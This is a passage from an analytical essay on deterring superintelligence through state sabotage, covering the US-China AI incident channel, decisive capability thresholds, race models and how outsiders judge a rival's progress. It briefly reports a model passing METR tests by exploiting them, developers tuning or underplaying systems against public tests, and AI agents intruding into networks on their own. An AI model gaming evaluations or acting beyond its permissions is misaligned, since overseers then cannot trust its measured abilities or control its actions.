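An attacker that wants to escalate step by step has to give the target time at each step to understand the message and respond. Suppose the attacker takes two months to notice that a recursion has begun, then allows three months each for covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and preparation for physical strikes, or 11 months in all. If the recursion takes a year to produce a decisive advantage, there is just enough time for every step. If it takes six months, the attacker has to skip steps, and the target may face a severe attack with hardly any warning.

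Hendrycks and Khoja respond to another critic, David Abecassis, who thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. They say that most projections give months to years, and that if the recursion would be faster, states could agree on earlier red lines with a wider margin. An earlier line would restore the warning time, but it would also be further from anything visibly dangerous, so the target could more plausibly say that its work is harmless and the attacker would have a weaker case for sabotage.

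Having to repeat attacks is a problem because Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can build something more dependable. Suppose a determined target is six months from crossing the threshold, and each successful attack puts it back to six months. The attacker then needs ten successes in a row to hold it for five years. If each attack works 80% of the time, the chance of ten successes is about 11%, and even at 95% it is only about 60%. The attacks will also have revealed many of the attacker's methods to the target. If sabotage is to delay superintelligence for years, most of that delay has to come from deterring the target rather than from repeatedly attacking it.

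### The US–China channel for AI incidents

Governments could reduce the uncertainty by talking about it, and the US and China began to do so in September 2026. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the US (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where Beijing writes "AI".

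In those passages, neither government said which capabilities would alarm it or what it would do about a rival that developed them, and neither defined "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

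The channel seems to be mainly for accidents. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. He thinks both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

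An accident channel would still help with one of the misreadings possible under MAIM. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network on its own, Beijing could mistake the intrusion for the first step of an attack, and Washington could make the same mistake about a Chinese agent. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, points out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. A phone line would let them try, but a government that was sabotaging its rival could use the same line to deny it. A worried attacker or target could therefore rely on the channel only if denials came with evidence.

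After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, whatever part AI played in it. This is the closest the two governments have come to a shared limit, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding covers only how armed forces use AI, so a state could fully honour it and still race toward a decisive threshold.

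*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing forum that borrows from the two countries' regular military talks on safety at sea. It finds that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. A narrow scope would probably exclude what kind of project would provoke sabotage, the question Hendrycks and Khoja most want governments to discuss. Neither government has much incentive to raise this question, since stating a red line would mean admitting it was prepared to attack the other's companies.

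Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, and officials were preparing the next round as part of the trade talks. According to 聯合新聞網, the two governments scheduled it for November 27.

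## Does AI progress have a decisive threshold?

A government needs a view on whether any level of AI capability is decisive before it can put a red line into those talks or decide when to carry out sabotage.

### How a lead could become permanent

A lead in AI research might reinforce itself if AI systems took over the research, as in the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja propose as a red line. *Against racing to AGI* describes and then disputes this argument, in which AGI could automate most or all labour, and large groups of AI systems working together could speed up science, production and decision-making until an economic lead became a military one.

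Whether such a loop accelerates depends on how much progress each round of improvement brings compared with the round before. Suppose the first round brings one unit of progress. If every later round brings 80% as much as the one before it, total progress never exceeds five units, and a rival has time to catch up. If every later round brings 120% as much, the first ten rounds bring about 26 units, and each round keeps bringing more than the last. Raising the ratio from just below one to just above it could therefore turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Researchers disagree about whether the ratio would be above or below one.

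A capability could also be decisive if it made a rival's defences ineffective. AI might make it much easier to locate warheads, long-range missiles and submarines, or let swarms of autonomous weapons knock out command systems before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI developments could "rupture the balance of power", and the clearest case would be a nuclear power losing its ability to retaliate. This could happen even if AI research as a whole were slowing, since one breakthrough in finding submarines might be enough.

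*Against racing to AGI* uses a stricter test than the decisive threshold. It asks whether AGI would bring what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to achieve complete world domination. Without such an advantage, the paper argues, there is no race in the proper sense, because a race needs an end state, and countries don't race to a level of GDP, for example. A state that fell behind could still catch up, and the leader's rivals could together keep it from dominating them.

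### Why nuclear deterrence might survive AGI

In the RAND collection, Fearon argues that AGI would not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He starts from North Korea, which has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and 2% of China's. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a major power. Now its weapons deter invasion by far richer and better armed countries. If a huge advantage in wealth and soldiers doesn't allow the US to overthrow the North Korean government, a further advantage from AGI probably wouldn't either.

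Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. AGI might make a state stronger without making it more willing to risk its cities.

To escape this situation, a state would need either a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that disarmed its rival. Such a strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time, which would depend on thousands of uncertain steps. A cyberattack on the rival's command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The rival could also choose its movements by something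 like a coin toss, which even a superintelligent system could not predict without detailed physical information.

A nearly perfect missile defence would face similar problems. Rivals could overwhelm it with manoeuvring missiles, or avoid it by smuggling small warheads into the country. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, and American missile defence seems to be part of the reason.

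These arguments are strong evidence against the idea that AGI would let its owner conquer a nuclear rival, but they do not rule out other thresholds. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed until the rival adapts, and that the speed of adaptation depends on politics and organisation. If a self-reinforcing lead let one side build in months what took the other years, the rival might be vulnerable for some time. Fearon doubts that many leaders would use such an opportunity, but Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state which believes its deterrent is about to fail may feel an "imperative to strike first".

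Countries without nuclear weapons have less protection. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also says that a one-sided ability to find every software flaw and disable an enemy's command systems "could greatly empower conventional operations, at least in the short run". A brief advantage could still be decisive if it lasted long enough to seize territory that nobody could later recover.

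Fearon also says that he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own. His argument therefore doesn't reassure an attacker that fears its rival will lose control of AGI. It is far from clear that nuclear weapons, which can deter a government, would also deter such a system.

### A threshold in the size of the lead

If today's best AI is at capability level 1, the next systems will be at level 2, and so on. People who favour racing seem to imagine a level that gives its holder power over everyone below it, including those only one level behind. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that one step may never matter that much, and that to have such power a state might need to be at level 30 while its rivals were at level 15.

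On this view, an attacker should watch both the target's progress and its lead over the attacker's own project. The target could reach level 30 without posing a decisive threat if the attacker had reached level 25. The attacker could therefore remove the danger by catching up, as a fast follower would.

A rival could close much of the gap at once by stealing a model's *weights*, the numbers that store what the model has learned, provided the rival could run and improve it. A widely used framework rates an AI company's security from 1 to 5, where 5 means the company can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. According to *Against racing to AGI*, companies are generally at level 2 or 3 and couldn't reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. The paper also cites evidence that advancing the frontier takes more effort than catching up with it.

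Turning AI capability into military power also takes time. *Against racing to AGI* draws on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who infer from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that states are unlikely to turn AI quickly into military dominance. CNAS shares this doubt. In Fearon's example, a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. Each delay gives a rival more time to respond, though a state with a self-reinforcing lead in robotics might shorten the delays too.

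Two of the paper's arguments are less helpful to an attacker. One is that sabotage, or the threat of it, can hold a leader back. A government deciding whether to carry out the sabotage can't treat that argument as a reason to relax.

The other concerns an *intelligence explosion*, a runaway recursion. The paper replies that this would raise the risk that humans lose control, and a state can't dominate the world with systems it doesn't control. That is a good reason for the leader not to race. But its rival would also suffer from the loss of control, perhaps irreversibly, so the start of the explosion could still be a threshold worth stopping the leader from crossing.

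### How much the models depend on a threshold

The question matters because game models of the AI race produce very different results depending on what the loser keeps. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two states each deciding when to deploy AGI. It covers racing to deploy, not sabotage, and uses "preemption" to mean deploying before the rival does.

Deployment costs $I$. With probability $\pi$ the system works safely and is worth $V$, of which the follower gets a share $S$ and the leader gets the rest. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state $D$. The leader can therefore expect

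$$(1-S)\,\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,$$

while the follower can expect

$$S\,\pi V-(1-\pi)D.$$

Both states suffer the catastrophe, so $D$ cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better if $V$ is above

$$V_P=\frac{I}{(1-2S)\,\pi}.$$

Unless $S$ is large, a state expects to gain from deploying only at a higher value. Between the two values, a state expects to lose by deploying but to lose more by letting its rival go first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". The table uses $I=1$, $\pi=0.5$ and $D=10$.

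| Follower's share $S$ | Value of AGI above which leading beats following | Value of AGI above which the leader expects to gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 21.8 |
| 0.49 | 100 | 23.5 |

When the follower gets nothing ($S = 0$), states race to deploy an AGI worth as little as 2, even though they expect a net loss unless it is worth more than 12. This suicide region closes when $S$ reaches about 0.45. The value needed to trigger a race grows without limit as $S$ nears one half, where coming second hardly matters. Setting $S$ to zero amounts to assuming a decisive threshold. Tan assumes that $S$ is about zero because he expects the first state with AGI to dominate in every field, but Fearon and *Against racing to AGI* dispute this.

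A worse catastrophe does not discourage the race in this model. Raising $D$ from 10 to 20 leaves the first row's trigger at 2 and extends the suicide region up to 22. If one state thinks its safety work is better than its rival's, a larger $D$ encourages it to go first. If it gives itself a 50% chance of building a safe system and its rival 40%, then with $D=10$ and $S=0$ it would rather lead than follow, however little AGI was worth.

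The follower's share $S$ affects sabotage in much the same way. Under the earlier hazard rule, with an attack costing 20 and a crossing causing a loss of 100, an attack was justified once the chance of a crossing reached about 1.2% per period. Suppose the loss from a crossing is instead $100(1-2S)$. When $S$ is 0.25, the loss is 50 and the required chance rises to about 3.2%. When $S$ is 0.4, the loss is 20, the same as the cost of an attack, so the attacker should never strike.

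Tan's result about catastrophe does not carry over to sabotage so easily. The harm from catastrophe, $D$, cancels out because a state that holds back expects its rival to deploy anyway. Successful sabotage would stop the rival and avoid the catastrophe, so a larger $D$ would strengthen the motive for sabotage.

Tan proposes agreements to share the gains from AGI, which would raise $S$. These agreements might also reduce the motive for sabotage, but only if rivals believed the winner would honor them. If AGI gave its owner lasting dominance, nobody could enforce the agreement, so rivals would have the least reason to trust it in the case where they most needed it. Tan also expects reliable monitoring to calm both sides while neither is close to AGI, but to set off a sprint once one of them is.

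Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume a threshold by definition, since they treat AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI. Two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. The country that gets AGI first receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If either accelerates, both incur a cost $c$ from the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance $x$, below one half, of still coming first. Each country will accelerate whatever the other does if

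$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c.$$

If $A=100$, $B=0$, $x=0.3$ and $c=10$, the left-hand side is 20 and both countries accelerate. If the loser gets 60 instead of nothing, the left-hand side falls to 8 and mutual restraint becomes stable. Mutual acceleration is still stable too, so each country still has to trust the other to choose restraint.

In a version with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any of them. If each country commits to one pace throughout, the first example allows restraint only if the baseline pace gives a high enough payoff before AGI arrives. With a 50% chance of AGI in each round, a country's payoff per round must be at least 10 higher when it holds back than when it accelerates alone. With a 1% chance, it needs to be only about 0.1 higher. Cooperation is therefore much easier to sustain when the threshold is distant than when it is near. Abraham and colleagues assume a constant chance,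 but it might rise as AI research accumulates.

Philip Root's RAND paper from June 2026 adds several dangers to the single-round game in which mutual sabotage is the dominant strategy. Root finds that "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds and the option of preemptive strikes each make the rivalry less stable. Shared existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. Wonder weapons amount to a decisive threshold, so the result describes how a threshold would affect the rivalry but, like the other models, is not evidence that one exists.

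### The pace of progress and the length of leads

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, came out in September 2024. Since then the highest score has risen in a straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability.

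The record rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 162.5 in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The largest single step was OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, which added six points, or about five months' progress at the usual rate. Every later record up to June 2026 added between 0.3 and 3.2 points. The index therefore shows no sudden jump of the kind a sharp threshold suggests, but it does show that one new technique can more than double the pace.

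The straight line is also weak evidence against a self-feeding lead. If AI were greatly speeding up its own development, the line should bend upwards, unless the remaining problems were getting harder at about the same rate. AI's help might also still be too small to affect the line.

Leads on the index are usually short. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI reports that the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

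Those figures count models, and a company often replaces its own record-holding model. Counted by company, the record changed hands only five times between September 2024 and early August 2026. OpenAI held it for three periods of six or seven months each, while Google held it twice, for about two weeks and about three weeks. Who leads also depends on the measure. On September 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes its own index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

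No company has had a secure lead, but an attacking state would care more about the gap between countries. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, was near the short end of that range. It scored 157.3, a level that an American model first passed on March 5.

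The best *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, are also only months behind the best closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI reported in October 2025. The average gap in scores was eight points, or nearly seven months' progress at the usual rate, so the lag is better described as several months than as exactly four. A state that fell behind could therefore recover much of the lost ground without stealing anything, as long as developers kept publishing strong models.

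Short leads are less reassuring if AI might speed up AI research. At 14 points a year, a seven-month lead is worth about eight points. If AI systems tripled the pace of research once they reached a certain level, the leader would gain about 25 points in the seven months before its rival reached that level. The record rose by roughly that much between September 2024 and June 2026. Such an acceleration could produce the gap between level 30 and level 15 that *Against racing to AGI* describes.

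### Why a smooth index does not rule out a threshold

An index of AI progress can rise steadily while the ability to do a particular task appears almost all at once. Many military tasks consist of a long chain of steps, and one failure can ruin the whole operation. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability, a small increase in that probability can greatly raise the chance that the whole operation succeeds.

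| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance of completing 50 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 61% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 90% |

If an AI system's success rate per step rose from 90% to 99%, it would go from almost never completing a 50-step operation to completing it more often than not. A test that scored the steps separately would show a gain of only nine percentage points. Fearon relies on the same arithmetic when he argues that a disarming nuclear strike has too many steps to be reliable. His argument is therefore stronger for very long chains than for short ones, and strongest where nobody can test the steps in advance, because then even a capable attacker wouldn't know its success rate per step.

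A chart's scale can also hide growth. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration in AI progress, one of its measures was the *time horizon*, the research organisation METR's estimate of the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon because its progress then looks roughly like a straight line. A straight line on that scale means that task length keeps doubling. If a damaging operation takes a skilled team a month, AI systems could look harmless on that measure until a few doublings before they could do it alone.

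Cybersecurity may offer an early example of an AI capability having sudden effects. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 8, 2026) describes a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and signs that AI is finding such flaws at scale. The record on the capabilities index rose by only about four points between early March and early June, close to its usual rate. The spike is still far from a decisive advantage. Developers can fix disclosed flaws, so the same ability can help defenders as well as attackers.

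The threshold also depends on the rival's defences, which no index of AI capability measures. A state can move the threshold further away by strengthening its defences, even as AI improves, or bring it closer by neglecting them. The same AI system could therefore give its owner a decisive advantage over one country and almost none over another, so two governments watching the same project could reasonably disagree about whether it was time to sabotage it.

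## Can outsiders tell how close a project is?

A government that has decided which capability it fears still has to work out how close its rival is to reaching it. Its evidence will be satellite images of building sites, trade records, published test scores and spies' reports, none of which directly measures the distance to a decisive threshold.

### What a rival can watch

| What a rival can watch | What it shows | What it misses |
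|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much computing power the target could use | New methods that need fewer chips |
| Data centres and their power use | Where the computers are and how busy | Whether they are training a new system or serving customers |
| Published test scores | What released systems can do | Systems the developer keeps to itself |
| Staff | Which problems the target is working on | Whether the work has succeeded |
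| Stolen files | Plans and results from the inside | Whatever the thief did not reach, and whether the files are genuine |

Chips are fairly easy to count, but the count can mislead. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a CNAS report on the dangers of Chinese AI, cites an estimate that the US would have more than ten times China's computing capacity if it stopped exporting advanced chips. Yet Remler finds that Chinese systems have trailed American ones by only three to 12 months over the past two years. An analyst who knew only the chip figures would probably have guessed a much wider gap. Remler thinks Chinese developers have kept up largely through *adversarial distillation* (training a system on the answers of a better one), which chip counts don't reveal.

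Heavy power use is also ambiguous because it can come from serving existing users. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, says it is pushing every chip to the limit just to answer its users' requests. From outside, that would look much like a company training a dangerous new system.

Test scores are useful evidence about Chinese projects because many Chinese models are open-weight, so outsiders can run their own tests. But developers can also adjust a system to suit a test. Remler reports that Tencent's models went from refusing 98% of harmful biology questions to refusing 6% over successive releases, and recovered only after public tests exposed the drop. He infers that Chinese developers fit their safety measures to published scores. A developer that feared sabotage could likewise adjust its public release to perform worse than the system it keeps private.

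Researchers can reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals, and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. A halt in publishing is weaker evidence in AI, where companies also have commercial reasons to stop.

Outsiders also need to know whether the target is aiming for the threshold at all. To judge whether China is pursuing AGI, CNAS considers four interpretations of its policy and concludes that the truth is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four.

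### Arnold's observability problem

MAIM works only if a government notices that its rival is close to superintelligence while it can still act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) doubts that the US or China could do this reliably. He suggests that the US might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. American spies might also miss a powerful new model design, and China would reach superintelligence first.

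Arnold mainly objects that Hendrycks and colleagues rely too much on computing power, chips and data centres. He would also track algorithms, model designs, data-efficient learning methods, talent and energy. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 and developed for considerably less money than American developers spent on comparable systems. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

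The example supports a narrower point than Arnold draws from it. DeepSeek published R1 itself, and the model gave China no decisive advantage, so nobody failed to notice a decisive threshold being crossed. The Cipher Brief, a security publication that Arnold quotes, concluded from the surprise that the intelligence agencies had done some initial research but never followed it up with a warning. A longer list of things to watch wouldn't fix that. The items Arnold adds are also harder to see than those already on the list, since a new algorithm may exist only in a few people's heads and files.

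He raises three further problems:

- Progress may come in bursts, so that a laboratory makes a breakthrough and uses it before its rivals have a clear picture. Each side knows this about the other, which gives both a reason to strike first.
- The work is spread over many laboratories, some with several sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the US alone. He thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than American ones, though their open models partly make up for it.
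- Watching means spying, and spying on a project to see how close it is looks the same as stealing its secrets to get there first. The target may also spread false information to seem less advanced than it is.

The warning time that IAPS expects would disappear in Arnold's worst case, a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days. No kind of monitoring would help much then, with or without MAIM, so the objection applies to any reliance on warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to critics at RAND that the danger of mistaken attacks comes from the race itself, and that reply also applies to Arnold's false positives.

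Epoch AI's index suggests that only a few laboratories are near the front. If so, the total number of laboratories matters less, and a government could concentrate on those few, although it might then miss an unexpected algorithm from a smaller group.

Spying could even make an attack less likely, since a rival that steals enough to keep up with the leader has less reason to sabotage it.

Arnold is more convincing about the AI-run inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for. He points out that the tools don't exist yet and may not until after AI has passed the critical thresholds. Until they do, each government has to rely on what it can find out without its rival's help.

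### Testers with full access also disagree

A spy who obtained a rival's system and ran every known test on it might still not know how capable it was. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, but the model sometimes passed by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. The estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those attempts, and METR did not consider either figure robust.

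If time horizons double every four months, the two readings are about a year and a half of progress apart, which is more than twice the average lag between Chinese and American models. An attacker would conclude from one reading that a rival's system could carry out a month-long operation alone, and from the other that it couldn't. It isn't obvious which reading to believe, because cheating on a test isn't the skill the test was meant to measure, but a system that finds ways round its instructions may be dangerous for that reason.

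In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores on the same day for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's set of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to a task, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models, but the higher one may matter more to a rival government because it is closer to what OpenAI can get out of its own system. Spies who stole the weights but not the software would measure something nearer the lower score.

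Remler's comparison of Chinese and American hacking ability has the same weakness. He uses scores on CyBench, a set of professional-level security challenges, and sets approximate thresholds for basic exploitation, multistep attacks and complex autonomous operations. But the scores come from several testers who used different software and sometimes different subsets of the challenges, and he notes that a model scores higher on the same tasks when the software around it is better. A model near one of the thresholds could therefore score above or below it depending on the test setup.

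Official testing is also slow. According to Remler, the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models as of June 2026, each weeks or months after the model's release. He adds that the British government's AI Security Institute had never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications.

Sometimes the best available evidence is the developer's own claim. MiniMax, another Chinese company, said in March 2026 that its new model handled 30% to 50% of its development workflow. Such a sign should matter most to anyone watching for an intelligence recursion, Hendrycks and Khoja's red line. But a company chooses what counts as part of the workflow, and investors like to hear that a product is improving itself, so the claim could be either an early warning or marketing.

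### Forecasts decades apart

If testers cannot tell how capable a system is today, it is even harder for forecasters to predict when future systems will reach a given level. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus showed August 2028 as the expected date for "weakly general AI". The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June that the median expert on its panel expected AGI in 2050, assuming it came before 2100.

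Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The institute defines AGI as outperforming a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while the Metaculus question requires much less. A government would have to decide which definition resembles the capability it fears, and CNAS's doubts about turning AGI into power suggest that neither might.

An attacker can't ignore the forecasts, because it needs a rough idea of how common dangerous projects are to judge how much weight to give a warning.

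### How often a warning would be wrong

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 projects under suspicion, and 50 of them (5%) are close to a decisive threshold. That is far more projects than exist, but it keeps the numbers whole. The attacker watches for a warning sign, such as a sudden rise in power use, that appears in 80% of the close projects and 20% of the others.

The sign will appear in 40 of the 50 close projects and in 190 of the 950 that are not close. Of the 230 projects the attacker flags, only 40, or about 17%, are close. The sign is four times as common in close projects as in the others, but most warnings are false because so few projects are close.

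Whether to act on the warning depends on the losses. With an attack costing $C=20$ and a crossing costing $L$, and no later chance to look again, the attacker should strike a flagged project if

$$0.17\,L > 20.$$

At $L=100$ the left-hand side is about 17, so the attacker should hold back. At $L=200$ it is about 35, so the attacker should strike, even though it knows that such warnings are false about 83% of the time. An attacker that fears a crossing enough can rationally attack on a warning it knows is probably false.

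The result depends heavily on the 5%, which is where the forecasts come in.

| Share of suspected projects that are close | Chance that a flagged project is close | Loss from a crossing above which the attacker should strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 515 |
| 5% | 17% | 115 |
| 10% | 31% | 65 |
| 20% | 50% | 40 |

Two analysts who agree on all the evidence could still give opposite advice. If $L$ is 100, an analyst who expects AGI around 2050 and puts the share at 1% would dismiss the warning, while one who expects AGI within a few years and puts the share at 20% would call for an attack.

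Detecting more of the close projects helps much less than reducing false alarms. If the sign appeared in every close project and still in 20% of the others, 21% of flagged projects would be close. If it still appeared in 80% of close projects but in only 5% of the others, 46% of flagged projects would be close. An intelligence agency under pressure never to miss a crossing will tend to work on detection. Inspections can reduce false alarms, because they let a harmless developer prove that it is harmless.

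Requiring a second, independent sign of the same quality would also raise the figure to 46%, though the attacker would then miss 18 of the 50 close projects instead of 10. But the signs in Arnold's example of the cloud computing service are not independent, because chip purchases, construction and power use would all rise together for the same innocent reason. The second and third signs would add almost no evidence, and an analyst who counted them as separate confirmations would be far too confident.

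Frequent checks also create false alarms. If the attacker checks a harmless project every three months, and each check has an independent 20% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag within a year is 59%. Remler counts seven leading Chinese developers. Even if none were close, checking each one once would flag at least one of them 79% of the time. In practice an error would often repeat from one check to the next, so these figures are upper estimates.

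If the target hid its work well enough that the sign appeared in only 40% of close projects, a flagged project would be close less than 10% of the time, and even the attacker with $L=200$ would narrowly hold back. This gives the target a strong incentive to hide and supports Arnold's suspicion that a state close to superintelligence would try to look less advanced than it is. The companies that worry Mueller create false alarms by exaggerating their progress to attract investment, so a rival may hear more about distant projects than close ones.

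A government that has time to wait can look again before striking a flagged project. If a second independent look clears the project, the chance that it is close falls back to 5%, and the attacker with $L=200$ should leave it alone.

### Warning signs for particular capabilities

In *Red Lines*, Remler proposes measuring what China's AI systems can do instead of how far behind China is. He argues that policy based on rankings makes Americans complacent when their lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks, and that a Chinese system able to run an autonomous cyber campaign would endanger the US no matter how good American systems were.

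He sorts the available measures into three groups:

- Knowledge and intelligence, which includes how well a model reasons, how long a task it can complete and how well it handles images and sound.
- Real-world value, which includes how well it does the work of particular professions, how many research tasks it can perform and how useful it is for military operations, cyberattacks and robotics.
- Technical design, which includes how much computing power went into training, how efficiently the model learns and how much it costs to run.

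He describes the cyber threshold most concretely. On his reading, DeepSeek-R1 and similar Chinese models could handle common security tests but needed a person to guide them through complex attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete some tasks at the level of a mid-ranking operator. He expected Chinese systems to reach that level sometime in 2026 and warned that an assessment made early in the year could be out of date by the end.

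To keep up, Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish an assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese AI release, with classified findings ready for officials within 96 hours. National laboratories would secretly test Chinese systems on military planning, autonomous hacking and biological weapons design, using scenarios from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. American AI companies would pool what they know about how hackers use AI, which could show which capabilities attackers find useful.

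Remler attaches no threat to any of his thresholds, so despite the title they are not red lines in the sense that MAIM requires. He has in mind export controls, investment restrictions and better information. His tests would be useful to someone considering sabotage, but they would come late, because they begin when a company releases a model. By then the model has finished training, and the company may have used it internally for months. The amount of computing power in use is one of his few measures that an outsider could observe before release, which again raises the problem of counting chips.

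His preference for absolute measures also fits some thresholds better than others. It makes sense to ask only whether a system exists that can disable a rival's command networks, and whether the networks could withstand it. But if the danger is a lead that compounds, the attacker also has to measure its own project, with the same unreliable tests.

### What players did with poor information

RAND has watched people work with this kind of evidence in simulated crises. In RAND's newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, Girven reports 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours.

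Predd and colleagues describe six runs of a game called Two Moonshots. The players advise the US president in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks for government support because its system has passed a performance threshold that the company claims represents AGI.

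The two turns test different kinds of knowledge. The Chinese report gave the players an intention, a budget and a deadline, and they had to judge whether the deadline was technically plausible. The government's experts could get access to the American company, but the players still had to judge whether its claim was true. They concluded that the US needs a better understanding of advanced AI at home as well as abroad.

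Players also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage, since their views on this shaped how much risk of a crisis with China they would consider. Those who worried most about falling behind recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's, while those who worried most about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. All of them had the same briefing, so they disagreed because of what they already believed, like the two analysts in the false-alarm example who start from different forecasts.

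The runs are better evidence of which facts American advisers would want and lack than of how likely an attack is. Predd and colleagues do not claim to measure that likelihood, and six sessions in which nobody faced real consequences could not show it.

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a newer game designed to study when competitors in the AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how beliefs about the course and timing of AI affect their willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents the results of the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. The second question bears on observability. If players who receive identical evidence but expect AGI at different dates make different decisions about attacking, better monitoring would prevent only some mistaken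 attacks. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) covers a related game about how national leaders make decisions while they develop AGI and bring it into their societies.

The side under attack also has trouble telling what is happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploited American anger about AI and job losses and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage, and could not determine who was responsible in time to respond usefully. Players at least knew from the scenario that something had gone wrong, which a real victim of low-level disruption might not know.

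## What attacks on nuclear programmes and data centres achieved

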